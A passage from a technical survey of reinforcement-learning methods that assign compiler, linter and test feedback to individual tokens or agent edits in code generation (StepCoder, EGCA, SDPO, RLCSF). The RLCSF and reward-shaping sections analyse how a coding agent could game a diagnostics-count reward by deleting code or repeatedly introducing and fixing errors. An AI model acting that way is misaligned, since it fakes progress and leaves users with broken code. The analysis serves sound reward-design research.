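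Easy problems benefit little from this curriculum. A correct `mean_positive` has one conditional, so its only stage is the whole task. In longer solutions, any code before the first conditional, such as `count = 0`, is given to the model until the last stage. The curriculum uses a parser only to find conditionals in a program already known to be correct.

Ouyang and colleagues ran a related experiment on DiffuCoder, a diffusion model that fills in masked tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. During training, they revealed the first quarter, half or three quarters of the reference solution. With test results as the reward, this raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, from 14.9% to between 15.0% and 16.0%. With a reward based on Pylint's score, which can still distinguish between programs that all fail the tests, revealing code lowered the LiveCodeBench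 score from 15.5% to between 13.8% and 14.4%. This fits the idea that partial solutions help mainly when success is rare. But the differences are small, and the share of revealed code stayed fixed, whereas StepCoder reduces it over time.

### Leaving out code that did not run

StepCoder's second part is a mask, a marking that excludes some tokens from the training loss. Leaving aside PPO's limit on the size of an update, the loss is

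$$L=-\sum_t m_t\,A_t\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage of token $t$, and $m_t$ is 1 if the token belongs to code that ran and 0 if it does not. Here $x$ includes any part of the reference solution that the model received.

When `mean_positive` runs on the list `[-1]`, the condition in line 4 is false, so the program skips lines 5 and 6 and crashes at line 7. The table compares this run with the one on `[4, 0]`.

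| Line of `mean_positive` | Runs on `[-1]` | Runs on `[4, 0]` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 `def mean_positive(xs):` | yes | yes |
| 2 `total = 0` | yes | yes |
| 3 `for x in xs:` | yes | yes |
| 4 `if x >= 0:` | yes | yes |
| 5 `total += x` | no | yes |
| 6 `count += 1` | no | yes, crashes here |
| 7 `return total / count` | yes, crashes here | no |

If `[-1]` is the only test, the mask excludes the two lines inside the `if` from the loss, so the reward of −0.6 affects only the other five. The mask works the same way on programs that pass. If a correct program contains a nonsensical branch that no test enters, plain PPO makes that branch more probable, while StepCoder excludes it from the loss.

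Dou and colleagues reason that code that did not run is irrelevant to the reward. If so, its share of the update is noise that would average out over many samples, and the mask removes it at once. The assumption is reasonable but not strictly true in Python. Line 6 makes `count` local to the function even if the line never runs. If the file also contained `count = 1` outside the function, line 7 would still crash on `[-1]`, and deleting line 6 would stop the crash. The mask would exempt line 6 from the update even though it caused the crash.

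The mask also removes fewer lines as the tests cover more of the code. Presumably a line counts as executed if any test reaches it, so with both lists in the table as tests, every line of `mean_positive` has run and the mask removes nothing. Dou and colleagues give an example in which one input runs only 75% of a reference solution, but their training problems have just three tests each on average. They plan to raise that to more than ten, which would make the reward more reliable and leave fewer lines to mask.

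### Results on APPS+

Dou and colleagues found that many problems in APPS were unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Some lacked inputs, outputs or a reference solution, and some reference solutions did not run or gave the wrong output. They removed or corrected these problems, partly by hand, and standardized the format of the tests. The resulting dataset, APPS+, contains about 7,400 problems, and its reference solutions average 22 lines. They used roughly half of the problems for training and a quarter each for validation and testing.

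The StepCoder paper then compares several methods of training the same model, the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved at the first attempt.

| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4 | 18.7 | 3.6 | 29.2 |
| Supervised on APPS+ | 50.1 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 29.8 |
| Plain PPO | 53.7 | 20.1 | 5.0 | 31.7 |
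| PPOCoder | 54.4 | 20.3 | 6.4 | 32.1 |
| RLTF | 55.1 | 20.8 | 6.4 | 32.7 |
| StepCoder, mask only | 58.7 | 21.7 | 7.1 | 34.6 |
| StepCoder, curriculum only | 58.4 | 23.3 | 8.6 | 35.5 |
| StepCoder | 59.7 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 36.1 |

RLTF, with its line penalty, beat plain PPO by one percentage point, or about 19 more solutions on a test set of 1,840 problems. The line penalty may account for only some of that gain, because RLTF also differs from plain PPO in other ways, such as its reward for the share of tests passed. This evidence suggests that information about where a program crashed helps a fairly capable model very little.

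The mask helped plain PPO more than it helped the curriculum. It raised plain PPO's score by 2.9 points, or about 54 problems, but added only 0.6 points to the curriculum's, or about 11 problems, nine of them introductory. This may be because the two parts overlap. In the early stages of the curriculum, the model writes only the end of a program, so fewer irrelevant tokens can add noise. The curriculum accounts for most of StepCoder's lead, and it relies mainly on having a correct solution to every training problem.

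Dou and colleagues report neither repeated training runs nor error bars. With 1,840 problems, chance gives each score a standard error of about 1.1 points. Testing all methods on the same problems makes the comparisons somewhat more precise, but variation between training runs makes them less precise. The 4.4-point gap between StepCoder and plain PPO is probably real. RLTF's one-point difference and the mask's last 0.6 points could easily be noise. StepCoder takes longer to train than plain PPO.

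StepCoder's lead mostly disappears on HumanEval, where it scored 78.7%, compared with 78.0% for both plain PPO and the original model, a difference of one problem out of 164. RLTF and PPOCoder both fell to 76.8%. On MBPP, StepCoder reached 67.0%, RLTF 65.2% and plain PPO 65.0%. Reinforcement learning largely preserved the model's other abilities, while supervised training on APPS+ lowered HumanEval to 55.5% and MBPP to 54.8%.

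### Most code that runs is correct

The mask can rule out lines that did not run, but it cannot identify which of the remaining lines is at fault. With `count = 0` added, every line of `mean_positive` runs on `[4, 0]`, so the mask keeps every token even though the result is wrong. The correct `total = 0` and the faulty `>=` both stay in the loss, and only PPO's value function could distinguish them.

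Kumar and colleagues make this objection and illustrate it with the same mistake, a `>=` that should be `>`, in a program that looks for increasing subsequences. Their method runs the faulty program and a reference solution on the same failing test and compares the values of their variables as they run. A second language model finds the first block where the two diverge, and that block receives the whole advantage. Starting from the same model and training on APPS+, they tried assigning credit to several different parts of the program.

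| Where the advantage goes | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens equally | 79.0 | 67.4 |
| A random block that ran | 79.6 | 67.1 |
| The last block where the programs diverge | 80.2 | 67.5 |
| The first block where the programs diverge | 82.1 | 68.9 |

Concentrating the advantage on a random block that ran was no better overall than spreading it evenly. So focusing the update on a few tokens achieves little unless they are the ones at fault, and the fact that a block ran is weak evidence that it is at fault. About 35% of the programs sampled in training ran without an error and had the required structure but still failed a test. The mask helps least with programs like these because it can remove only branches that no test entered.

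Kumar and colleagues also list a version of StepCoder with the mask, which scores 78.7% on HumanEval and 67.0% on MBPP, slightly below their evenly spread baseline. Both figures match the ones Dou and colleagues published for the full method, including the curriculum. They may come from that paper rather than a new training run. If so, they would be little evidence of the mask's effect on its own.

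A mask cannot cover a line that the program omits. The faulty program has no tokens for `count = 0`, so StepCoder can neither penalize its absence nor exclude it. A record of execution also may not distinguish between pieces of code on the same line. *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by StepCoder's lead author, uses a Python tool called Coverage, which works mainly on whole lines, to check which code the tests reach. If StepCoder uses a similar record, a conditional written on one line, such as `total += x if x > 0 else 0`, counts as fully executed whichever half Python evaluated.

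### Programs that never start

A program that fails to parse executes no lines. Taken literally, StepCoder's algorithm would set the mask to 0 for every token, and the reward of −1 would have no direct effect on the policy. The model could learn to avoid syntax errors only indirectly, from the rewards of programs that do parse. The training code may instead turn the mask off in such cases and include every token in the update, as plain PPO does. The paper gives no rule for this, and the description of the public repository, *APPS_Plus* by Ablustrund, covers only the dataset, not the training code.

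The results don't show which rule StepCoder uses either. Dou and colleagues found fewer compile errors after training with StepCoder, but either rule could produce that drop. Compile errors were also rare before training. The scale of their chart ends at 0.6%, while runtime errors and failed tests reach tens of percent. For this model writing Python, the lowest reward, given when code fails to compile, therefore hardly mattered, and the compiler contributed almost nothing to training.

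The missing rule would matter much more in a language whose compiler also checks names and types. Python runs `mean_positive` until it needs the value of `count`, which leaves a record of the lines that ran before the crash. A Java compiler rejects the equivalent program because `count` has no declaration, so nothing runs and the mask has no record to use. The compiler's diagnostic still includes a location, which Kumar and colleagues use. When a program does not compile, they assign the whole advantage to the span that the compiler reports and exclude all other tokens from the update. About 8% of their training samples did not compile, but none of their comparisons isolates the effect of this step.

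## How can a finding be assigned to single tokens or to an agent's edits?

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 assign a tool's finding to something smaller than a whole program. They differ mainly in how they identify the responsible tokens, which can be done using the location in the tool's report, a fixed rule for each kind of finding, or the model itself after it has read the message. One proposal rewards an agent's edits instead of tokens.

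### Moving the whole advantage to the reported span

Kumar and colleagues call their method Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment (EGCA). It starts from GRPO's single advantage $A$ for each program, with 16 programs in a group. The reward is the share of tests passed, or zero if the program breaks structural requirements that a second language model derived from the reference solution. EGCA then divides $A$ among the program's tokens. If the program stops with an error and the reported span contains $n$ tokens, token $t$ receives

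$$a_t=\begin{cases}A/n & \text{if } t \text{ is in the reported span,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a program of $T$ tokens is correct or breaks the structural requirements, each token gets $A/T$. For wrong answers, the formula for errors applies to the first block that diverges from the reference solution. The shares always add up to $A$, so the location changes how the update is distributed across tokens but not its total weight.

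Suppose that in a group of four programs, two pass all tests, one fails all of them, and the fourth, `mean_positive`, crashes on every input. The mean reward is 0.5, so `mean_positive` has an advantage of −0.5. Spreading that advantage over the program's 60 tokens gives each about −0.008. Concentrating it on the five tokens of `count += 1` gives each −0.1, twelve times as much. If the same line crashed in a 300-token program, its tokens would still get −0.1 each, whereas RLTF's line penalty would grow fivefold.

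EGCA also subtracts a baseline, unlike RLTF's line penalty, but this causes two problems. If all 16 programs fail every test, all advantages are zero and the reported location has no effect. A faulty program can also have a positive advantage. For example, a program that crashes on one test of ten has a reward of 0.9. If the group's mean is 0.4, the program's advantage is +0.5, and the formula puts all of it on the line that crashed, so the update would make the faulty line more probable.

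How often this happens depends on which errors count. The paper's main text counts runtime errors too, while an appendix counts only programs that fail to parse or compile. Such programs pass no tests, so their advantage is never positive. Wrong answers pose the same problem under either definition, because a program that passes most of its tests can score above the group's mean.

EGCA's lead over GRPO is weak evidence that compiler locations help, because so few training samples failed to compile. Another experiment suggests that the locations contributed little. Kumar and colleagues replaced the 7-billion-parameter model that finds the faulty block in wrong answers with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. EGCA then scored 78.9% on HumanEval and 66.1% on MBPP, no better than GRPO, although the compiler presumably reported the same kind of spans as before. The smaller model also derives the structural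 requirements, however, and worse requirements may have hidden a small benefit from the compiler locations.

RLTF did worse in the same comparison, scoring 77.9% and 64.5%, slightly below the untrained model. CodeRL+, which adds a training task about how programs behave when they run, came closest to EGCA, within one HumanEval problem. Training with EGCA takes 18% longer than with GRPO.

### A separate sum for every token

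Instead of dividing up one advantage, Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, calculate a reward for each token. They train with PPO, and for general Python tasks the reward of token $t$ is

$$R_t=0.1\,R_{\text{syntax}}(t)+0.1\,R_{\text{lint}}(t)+0.1\,R_{\text{flow}}(t)+0.7\,R_{\text{tests}}(t)+\lambda_{\text{KL}}R_{\text{KL}}(t).$$

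The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and the data-flow term works much as it does in PPOCoder. The other three terms are assigned to tokens in different ways.

The syntax term comes from a modified version of SynCode, a tool that normally stops a language model from writing tokens the grammar does not allow. The modified version lets the model write these tokens and flags them during generation. If the model leaves out the colon after `for x in xs`, such a checker would flag the line break, because no valid program continues that way. The flag can also come later than the mistake. If the model writes `total = (0` without the closing parenthesis and then `for x in xs:` on the next line, the first impossible token is the colon, because Python ignores line breaks inside parentheses and `(0 for x in xs` is the start of a valid expression.

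The linter term comes from Ruff, a Python linter that checks the finished program for syntax errors, likely bugs and security problems. The training procedure maps each finding back to the tokens responsible. A test result has no location, so the procedure spreads it evenly over all the code. Explanations the model writes around the code get neither reward nor penalty. The paper describes this token-level mapping only in prose, while its pseudo-code adds the scores into one number per program.

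How much a finding stands out depends on whether "evenly" means that every token gets the full test reward or that the tokens share it. Suppose that Ruff reports the line `count += 1` in a 60-token program that fails its tests. The finding is worth −1 on each token of that line, with a weight of 0.1, and the failed tests are worth −1, with a weight of 0.7. If every token gets the full test penalty, the reported line has −0.8 per token and the rest of the program −0.7, so the location hardly matters. If the tokens share one test penalty, the figures are −0.112 and −0.012, and the reported line stands out clearly. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues mention a length bias in their rewards as an open problem. That fits the first reading, under which a passing program of 120 tokens gets twice the total test reward of a passing program of 60.

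After training on 5,000 Python tasks, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct solved 65.3% of MBPP problems at the first attempt, up from 46.0%. On MBPP+, a version with more tests, it solved 55.6%, up from 41.3%. In a second experiment, the model learned to write programs for a service robot. The syntax and linter terms kept their weights of 0.1, and feedback from a robot simulator had a weight of 0.8. The table shows the results on the 80 tasks of the RoboEval benchmark, with a larger model without this training for comparison.

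| Outcome | 1.5B before | 1.5B after | 7B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python error | 77 | 11 | 5 |
| Physically impossible in the simulator | 3 | 28 | 19 |
| Ran but did not solve the task | 0 | 27 | 26 |
| Solved | 0 | 14 | 30 |

Of the 66 tasks that no longer ended in a Python error, 14 were solved and 52 failed at a later stage. This is a large improvement for a small model, but it is impossible to tell how much of it comes from rewarding individual tokens. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues did not train the same model with the same rewards given as one sum at the end of each program, and they name such an ablation as future work.

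Part of the 19-point gain on MBPP, from 46.0% to 65.3%, may come from learning the expected answer format. Kumar and colleagues report 69.2% for the same model without further training, which is higher than the score it reached here after training. The two evaluations may have used different prompts or versions of the benchmark, but the low starting score suggests that the untrained model often gave answers the evaluation could not parse.

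### Letting the model interpret the error text

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which does not map errors to tokens. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the probabilities of another, the teacher, which is usually stronger. In SDPO, the same model is both student and teacher, and the teacher's only advantage is that it has seen the feedback.

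The model first writes a program $y$ for a task $x$, and the training environment runs it and returns feedback $f$ as text. For a crash, the text might contain "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero", a line number and the input that caused it. For a wrong answer, it contains the input, the output and the expected output. The model then receives the task again, together with the feedback and the instruction to solve the task correctly. It does not write a new program. Instead, SDPO goes through the old one and computes, at each position, how probable every possible next token is now that the model has read the feedback. The advantage of a token $v$ at position $t$ is

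$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

A token's score is positive if the feedback made the token more probable and negative if the feedback made it less probable. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback toward its probabilities with the feedback.

This lets SDPO teach a model to write a line it left out. Suppose the feedback on `mean_positive` is that `count` has no value. The table shows how the probabilities at the start of line 3, just after `total = 0`, might change.

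| Next token | Probability without feedback | Probability with feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for` (the token in the program) | 80% | 20% | −1.39 |
| `count` | 10% | 70% | +1.95 |
| All others | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The update makes `count` more probable at the point where `count = 0` is missing, which RLTF's line penalty could not do. If the tests also return "output 2.0, expected 4.0" for the list `[4, 0]`, the model may infer that zero should not count and lower the probability of `>=`, an error that no static tool would report.

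SDPO treats the line number in an error message as just part of the text, and it works without one. In one example from Hübotter and colleagues, the model is asked to return all numbers from 1 to n and answers with `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback, "Don't include n," doesn't identify a location in the code, but the probabilities change mainly at the few tokens that have to be different.

The model therefore infers the error's location from the error message, and nothing checks that inference. Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail to learn if the feedback is uninformative or misleading. It would presumably do no better if it misread a correct message.

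Training can also become unstable, because the teacher changes whenever the student does. In Hübotter and colleagues' main experiment, the best score was 36.1% when the teacher was always the current model, 48.8% when the teacher was frozen at the start, and 49.3% when the teacher's parameters slowly followed the student's.

### How well SDPO works on code

That experiment used Qwen3-8B, which solved 27.9% of 131 recent LiveCodeBench problems before training. GRPO raised this to 41.2% and SDPO to 48.8%, and SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated programs. The model was trained and evaluated on the same problems, with a random half of the tests available during training, so the scores measure how well it learned to solve those problems and don't show how well it would do on new ones.

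A breakdown by feedback type shows how much the messages contributed. If the model had already solved a task in another sample, SDPO could show it that solution with or without the output of the failed run.

| Feedback shown to the model | Score within 60 training steps |
|---|---|
| Output of the failed run | 39.9% |
| A correct solution from another sample | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, plus the failed program itself | 44.5% |

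When given only the output of the failed run, SDPO did about as well as GRPO, which uses an ordinary reward. This output was much more useful alongside correct solutions. The standard prompt includes the output only if none of the model's samples solved the task. GRPO gets no training signal from such a task when all rewards are equal, which probably explains why the combination works so well. But the output includes reports of failed tests as well as crashes, so the experiment doesn't show what compiler or linter messages would achieve without tests.

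Hübotter and colleagues also averaged the token advantages over each program, which removes information about location. This version still beat GRPO. Giving each token its own advantage worked better, and giving advantages to alternative tokens at each position worked best. So both the content of the feedback and its assignment to tokens matter.

SDPO depends on the model's ability to use the feedback. It was only slightly better than GRPO for the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters), and the gap was larger for bigger models. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was worse than GRPO. Combining the two kinds of advantage helped the 0.6-billion-parameter model but slightly hurt the 8-billion-parameter one.

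Size is not the whole explanation, though. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) repeated the comparison on LiveCodeBench with four training runs per model. In one set of its results, SDPO led GRPO by 4.8 points for Qwen3-8B (48.6% against 43.8%) and by 3.8 points for Qwen3-14B, so the lead did not grow with model size. The lead was 13.2 points for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which is similar in size to Qwen3-8B. *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (2026) left out its first runs with Qwen3-14B as inconclusive and suggests that larger models may need different training settings.

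Results outside contest problems are less encouraging. *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026) applied SDPO to a 120-billion-parameter model on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast code for graphics processors. The feedback included whether the code compiled and any error traces. The model scored 26.3% with this feedback and 30.4% without it. Scores with feedback ranged from 18.8% to 35.6% across three runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but there was no sign that the error text helped.

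*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) raises a theoretical objection to SDPO, which compares probabilities at each position separately. An early choice therefore gets no penalty for a disagreement that appears only later. If the missing counter affects the comparison only at `count += 1`, then `for` gets no penalty, whereas PPO's value function could pass some of the penalty back to it. The paper constructs a two-step problem in which training of this kind never improves on its starting point. The omission may matter less in practice, since Hübotter and colleagues found no measurable gain from a version that accounts for later effects.

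### From tokens to an agent's actions

Delayed effects are more common when a model works as an agent, because it may read files, edit them and run commands for a long time before anything fails. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) tested two methods related to SDPO on agents that repair code. Both produced substantially fewer strictly correct repairs than GRPO, and the gap did not appear to narrow during training.

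Newer methods use self-distillation more selectively. *OPRD* (2026) trains coding agents to imitate their own successful runs and uses distillation only for failed ones, with a teacher whose prompt includes an added reminder. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used a more local version to train its model Composer 2.5. This version inserts a short hint at the point where the model should have acted differently, for example before a bad tool call or a style violation, and uses the model's probabilities after the hint as the teacher. Unlike SDPO, it requires knowing where the mistake is, which a diagnostic with a reliable location could supply.

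An agent's edit can also earn a reward directly, based on what it does to the code. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes this as RLCSF, which is unrelated to Jain and colleagues' RLCF. A language server is a program that supplies code editors with definitions, types and diagnostics. Zhang's tool, Lanser-CLI, lets an agent query a language server from the command line and saves each response with the exact versions and settings that produced it. Anyone with the same code and setup can recompute the reward.

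After each action, RLCSF looks at three quantities. $D$ is the number of diagnostics. $S$, between 0 and 1, measures whether a planned edit has passed safety checks such as a preview without conflicts. $A$, also between 0 and 1, is the tool's confidence that it has found the piece of code the agent meant. (It is not an advantage.) Together they form the potential, a score for the current state of the code:

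$$\Phi_t=-w_D D_t+w_S S_t+w_A A_t.$$

The reward for an action is the change in this score, minus a penalty if the tool reports an error of its own, such as an ambiguous reference:

$$r_t=\gamma\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}-w_E E_t.$$

$E_t$ is 1 if there was such an error and 0 otherwise. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1.

In Zhang's example, an agent renames the function `load_data` to `read_data`. The number of diagnostics falls from 5 to 2, the safety score rises from 0 to 1, and the confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.94. With weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, no tool error and no discounting, the reward is

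$$0.5\times 3+0.4\times 1+0.1\times 0.24=1.924.$$

If an edit changes none of the three quantities but runs into a conflict, the reward is −0.5.

Most of the 1.924 comes from the diagnostics, and the formula depends only on how many remain, not on why the others disappeared. If the agent instead deletes the code behind all five diagnostics, and nothing else needs that code, it earns 0.5 × 5 + 0.424 = 2.924 with the same safety and confidence terms, one point more than for the rename. In `mean_positive`, inserting `count = 0` removes one diagnostic and earns 0.5, the same as replacing the whole function body with `return 0`.

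In RLCSF, Zhang gives credit for a change in diagnostics only if both counts cover the same part of the code. Otherwise, an agent could lower the count by checking the whole repository first and then only a file without errors. The agent can still lower the count by deleting code inside the part being checked.

The plain count can also overreward a minor fix. One missing import can cause a dozen diagnostics, so adding it would earn twelve times as much as repairing a serious error that causes only one.

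### When shaping leaves the best policy unchanged

RLCSF takes its form from reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide the agent before it completes the task. These rewards can easily change which behavior earns the most reward overall. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. It got a reward for riding toward the goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles. A coding agent with a reward for removing errors but no penalty for adding them could repeatedly introduce and fix the same error.

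Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without changing which policy is best. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ should be $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ can be any function of the state. Apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of change preserves the best policy in every task.

The reason is that almost all the extra rewards cancel. In an episode of $N$ steps, their discounted sum is

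$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}\gamma^{t-1}\big(\gamma\Phi_t-\Phi_{t-1}\big)=\gamma^N\Phi_N-\Phi_0,$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If an agent changes the parameters of a function and this breaks three callers, it loses 1.5 under Zhang's weights. Without discounting, it gets exactly 1.5 back when it repairs them. A necessary but temporary mess therefore costs nothing overall, and repeating the cycle earns nothing.

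Two terms remain. $\Phi_0$ describes the code before the agent started and is the same for every attempt at the task, but $\Phi_N$ depends on what the agent did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this can change which policy is best. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states with task rewards of 0 and 100. If their potentials are 1,000 and 10 and there is no discounting, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the agent learns to prefer the state with no task reward. The solution is to set the final state's potential to zero, even if the episode ended only because the agent reached its step limit.

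Zhang's formula has no special rule for the end of an episode. The table shows what difference such a rule would make for a repository with five diagnostics. It counts only the diagnostics term and treats the decision to stop as the last action.

| What the agent does | Reward for its edits | Extra reward for stopping if the final potential is zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | 0 | +2.5 | 2.5 |
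| Repairs three errors | +1.5 | +1.0 | 2.5 |
| Deletes the code behind all five | +2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

Without the rule, the agent keeps only the reward for its edits, so deletion earns the most. With the rule, all three attempts earn the same total, and only the task reward can make one better than another. Test results would then determine whether deletion was a good choice. But without a task reward, the corrected shaping gives the agent no reason to prefer a repair to doing nothing.

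The rule also limits which training methods can use the signal. If GRPO sums each attempt's rewards and compares the sums, it would learn nothing from the diagnostics, because every attempt at the task would have the same shaping total. A method with a value function can still benefit. The reward arrives right after the edit, so the value function needs less experience to learn which states are promising, and the method can learn faster without changing its goal.

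Zhang intends the reward to aid learning alongside a reward for completing the task, and notes that the penalty for tool errors may change the best policy because it is not a difference of potentials. Zhang proves that, without discounting, an action that makes none of the three quantities worse and causes no tool error never earns a negative reward. The paper contains worked examples but no training run, and no other published work appears to have trained a model with RLCSF. It is therefore still unknown whether rewarding edits for removing diagnostics helps an agent.

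Klassen notes that learning becomes easy if the potential of each state equals the total reward an agent can still earn from there by acting as well as possible. To be useful as a potential, a count of diagnostics would have to approximate this total, so that code with fewer diagnostics was closer to passing its tests. In `mean_positive`, the count reaches zero as soon as `count = 0` is in place, even though the comparison is still wrong.

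## Which line is to blame for a static error?

RLTF, RLCF and EGCA all use the position in an error message to decide which tokens to penalize. That position is on the reported line, where the tool detected the error, but a programmer might fix the program on a different line, the repair line. For a model that writes from left to right, the dead end also matters. This is the token after which no continuation could make the program valid.

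### One error, three places

*Generative Compilation* contains a Rust example in which all three differ. Shortened, it looks like this:

```rust
let tag = &msg[..4];
msg.drain(..4);
let prio = tag.starts_with("HIGH");
```

Line 1 makes `tag` a reference to the first four characters of the text `msg`, line 2 deletes those characters, and line 3 tries to read them through `tag`. Rust forbids changing a value while a reference to it is still in use. The compiler's main marker points to line 2, but the repair belongs in line 1, where `tag` should be a copy. Lines 1 and 2 would be fine if nothing used `tag` again. The error becomes unavoidable only at the dot after `tag` in line 3, because the program must then read `tag`.

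If $L$ is the set of programs that a checker accepts, the dead end of a program $y$ is the position

$$t^*=\min\{\,t:\ y_{\le t}\,w\notin L\ \text{ for every continuation } w\,\}.$$

In `mean_positive`, the reported line is line 6, `count += 1` (or the return line, if the program crashes on `[-1]`), and the repair is to add the missing `count = 0` near the top. The location of the dead end depends on how strict the checker is. If every variable must have a value on every path, the dead end is the `+=` in line 6, because after writing only `count`, the model could still have continued with `= 1`. A lenient checker, which reports only variables that can never have a value, would allow even the `+=`, because adding `else: count = 0` below line 6 would make the function run on some lists that begin with a negative number.

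In RLCF's Java example, where `content` has no method `append`, the repair may belong in the call or in the declaration of `content`. If `content` is a `String` and the program builds text piece by piece, a programmer would probably change the declaration to `StringBuilder`, perhaps thirty lines earlier. In either case, the program can no longer compile once the model writes `append`, because no later text can change the declared type. Jain, Adiole and colleagues (2023) explain in *Tuning Models of Code with Compiler-Generated Reinforcement Learning Feedback* that such gaps between a mistake and the resulting error are common in code because a declaration changes how the compiler interprets everything after it.

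### How often programmers repair the reported line

Programming-language researchers have studied this gap for decades, especially in languages such as OCaml, where programmers rarely have to declare types. The type checker collects constraints from each expression (`+` needs two integers, all branches of a function must return the same type) and usually reports the place where it first finds a contradiction. Pavlinovic, King and Wies note in *Finding Minimum Type Error Sources* that the mistake may be elsewhere. A checker that processed the constraints in a different order could report a different place. Wand (1986) proposed in *Finding the Source of Type Errors* that the checker record which code led to each deduction, so that it could explain how the contradiction arose.

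*Learning to Blame* (Seidel, Sibghat and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a student whose function `sumList` should add up a list of integers. When the input is empty, the function returns the empty list `[]` instead of 0. Otherwise it returns `hd + sumList tl`, the first element plus the sum of the rest. OCaml reports the error at `sumList tl`, because `+` needs an integer and the function seems to return a list. The student has to change `[]`, but type checking alone cannot establish this, since replacing `+` with the operator that joins two lists would also remove the error.

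Seidel and colleagues measured how often the OCaml compiler reports a type error at a different place from the one the programmer changes to fix it. They recorded what 102 students submitted to the compiler in two runs of a university course. They paired each program that failed type checking with the student's next version that passed, and treated the expressions the student had changed as the true location of the error. They removed pairs in which the student had rewritten much of the program, leaving about 5,000 pairs.

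| How the location was chosen | Correct at the first guess |
|---|---|
| Random expression from the type error slice | 30% |
| Mycroft | 40% |
| OCaml compiler | 44% |
| SHErrLoc | 56% |
| NATE | 72% |

A type error slice is a minimal set of expressions that together produce the error. The slices contained about ten expressions on average, and about three of them counted as correct places to make a change. Two random guesses from the slice were right 47% of the time, slightly more often than the compiler's single report. Mycroft and SHErrLoc analyze all the constraints together. Seidel and colleagues' tool, NATE, is a classifier trained on students' repairs from one run of the course and tested on the other.

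Compilers locate errors more accurately in C. In *MACER*, Chhatbar, Ahmed and Kar (2020) examined student programs that failed to compile and whose repair changed a single line. The compiler had reported that line in about 80% of cases. Including the lines directly above and below raised the figure to about 90%, which makes sense because C compilers sometimes report a missing semicolon on the following line. *Targeted Example Generation for Compilation Errors* (2019), which draws on more than 15,000 student programs, also gives 80% for the reported line, and 86% for tools that try repairs at several places and test the results.

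The 80% and the 44% are not directly comparable. Finding the right line is easier than finding the right expression, and C programmers declare their types, which gives the compiler some evidence of what they intended. The C figure also comes from programs that needed a change to one existing line, so it probably leaves out errors like the one in `mean_positive`, which is fixed by adding a line.

The reported location of a syntax error is more reliable in some languages than in others. *SYNFIX* (2021) describes the Java compiler as crucial for finding the faulty line. Once a repair model had that line, adding the text of the error message improved its accuracy by only about 2.7%. Python's reported positions were less dependable in *Automated Correction for Syntax Errors in Programming Assignments using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016). When the position was wrong, the repair tool ignored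 the whole reported line and continued from the end of the previous line.

The text of an error message can be useful even without a location. *Repair Is Nearly Generation* (2022) found that, for languages with imprecise error positions, removing the position and giving a language model only the text worked well. This favours methods like SDPO, which let the model read the message, over methods like RLTF's line penalty, which uses the location and drops the message. Seidel and colleagues cite earlier research in which novice programmers also often focused on the reported location and ignored the message.

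If the reported line is right 80% of the time, one line penalty in five falls on a line that needs no change. Many of these misplacements are systematic, so they would not average out over more samples. For example, tools always report a missing initialization where the program uses the variable. Penalizing the two neighbouring lines as well would more often include the line that needs repair, but at least two of the three lines would usually be correct. For type errors, a type error slice might make a better mask, because no change outside the slice can remove the error. In Seidel and colleagues' data, slicing reduced the number of candidate expressions by a factor of seven. None of the training methods described so far uses type error slices.

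The accuracy figures for C and OCaml come from students' code, and language models make different mistakes. The most common error in Chhatbar and colleagues' data was a missing symbol after an expression, such as a semicolon. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) found that 94% of compilation errors in TypeScript code written by language models were failed type checks and only 6% were syntax errors. The 80% figure may therefore be too optimistic for code models.

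### Finding the dead end

An ordinary compiler cannot find the point after which no continuation would make the code valid, because it treats unfinished code as faulty. For example, it reports an error for `return total /`, even though adding a divisor could complete the line correctly.

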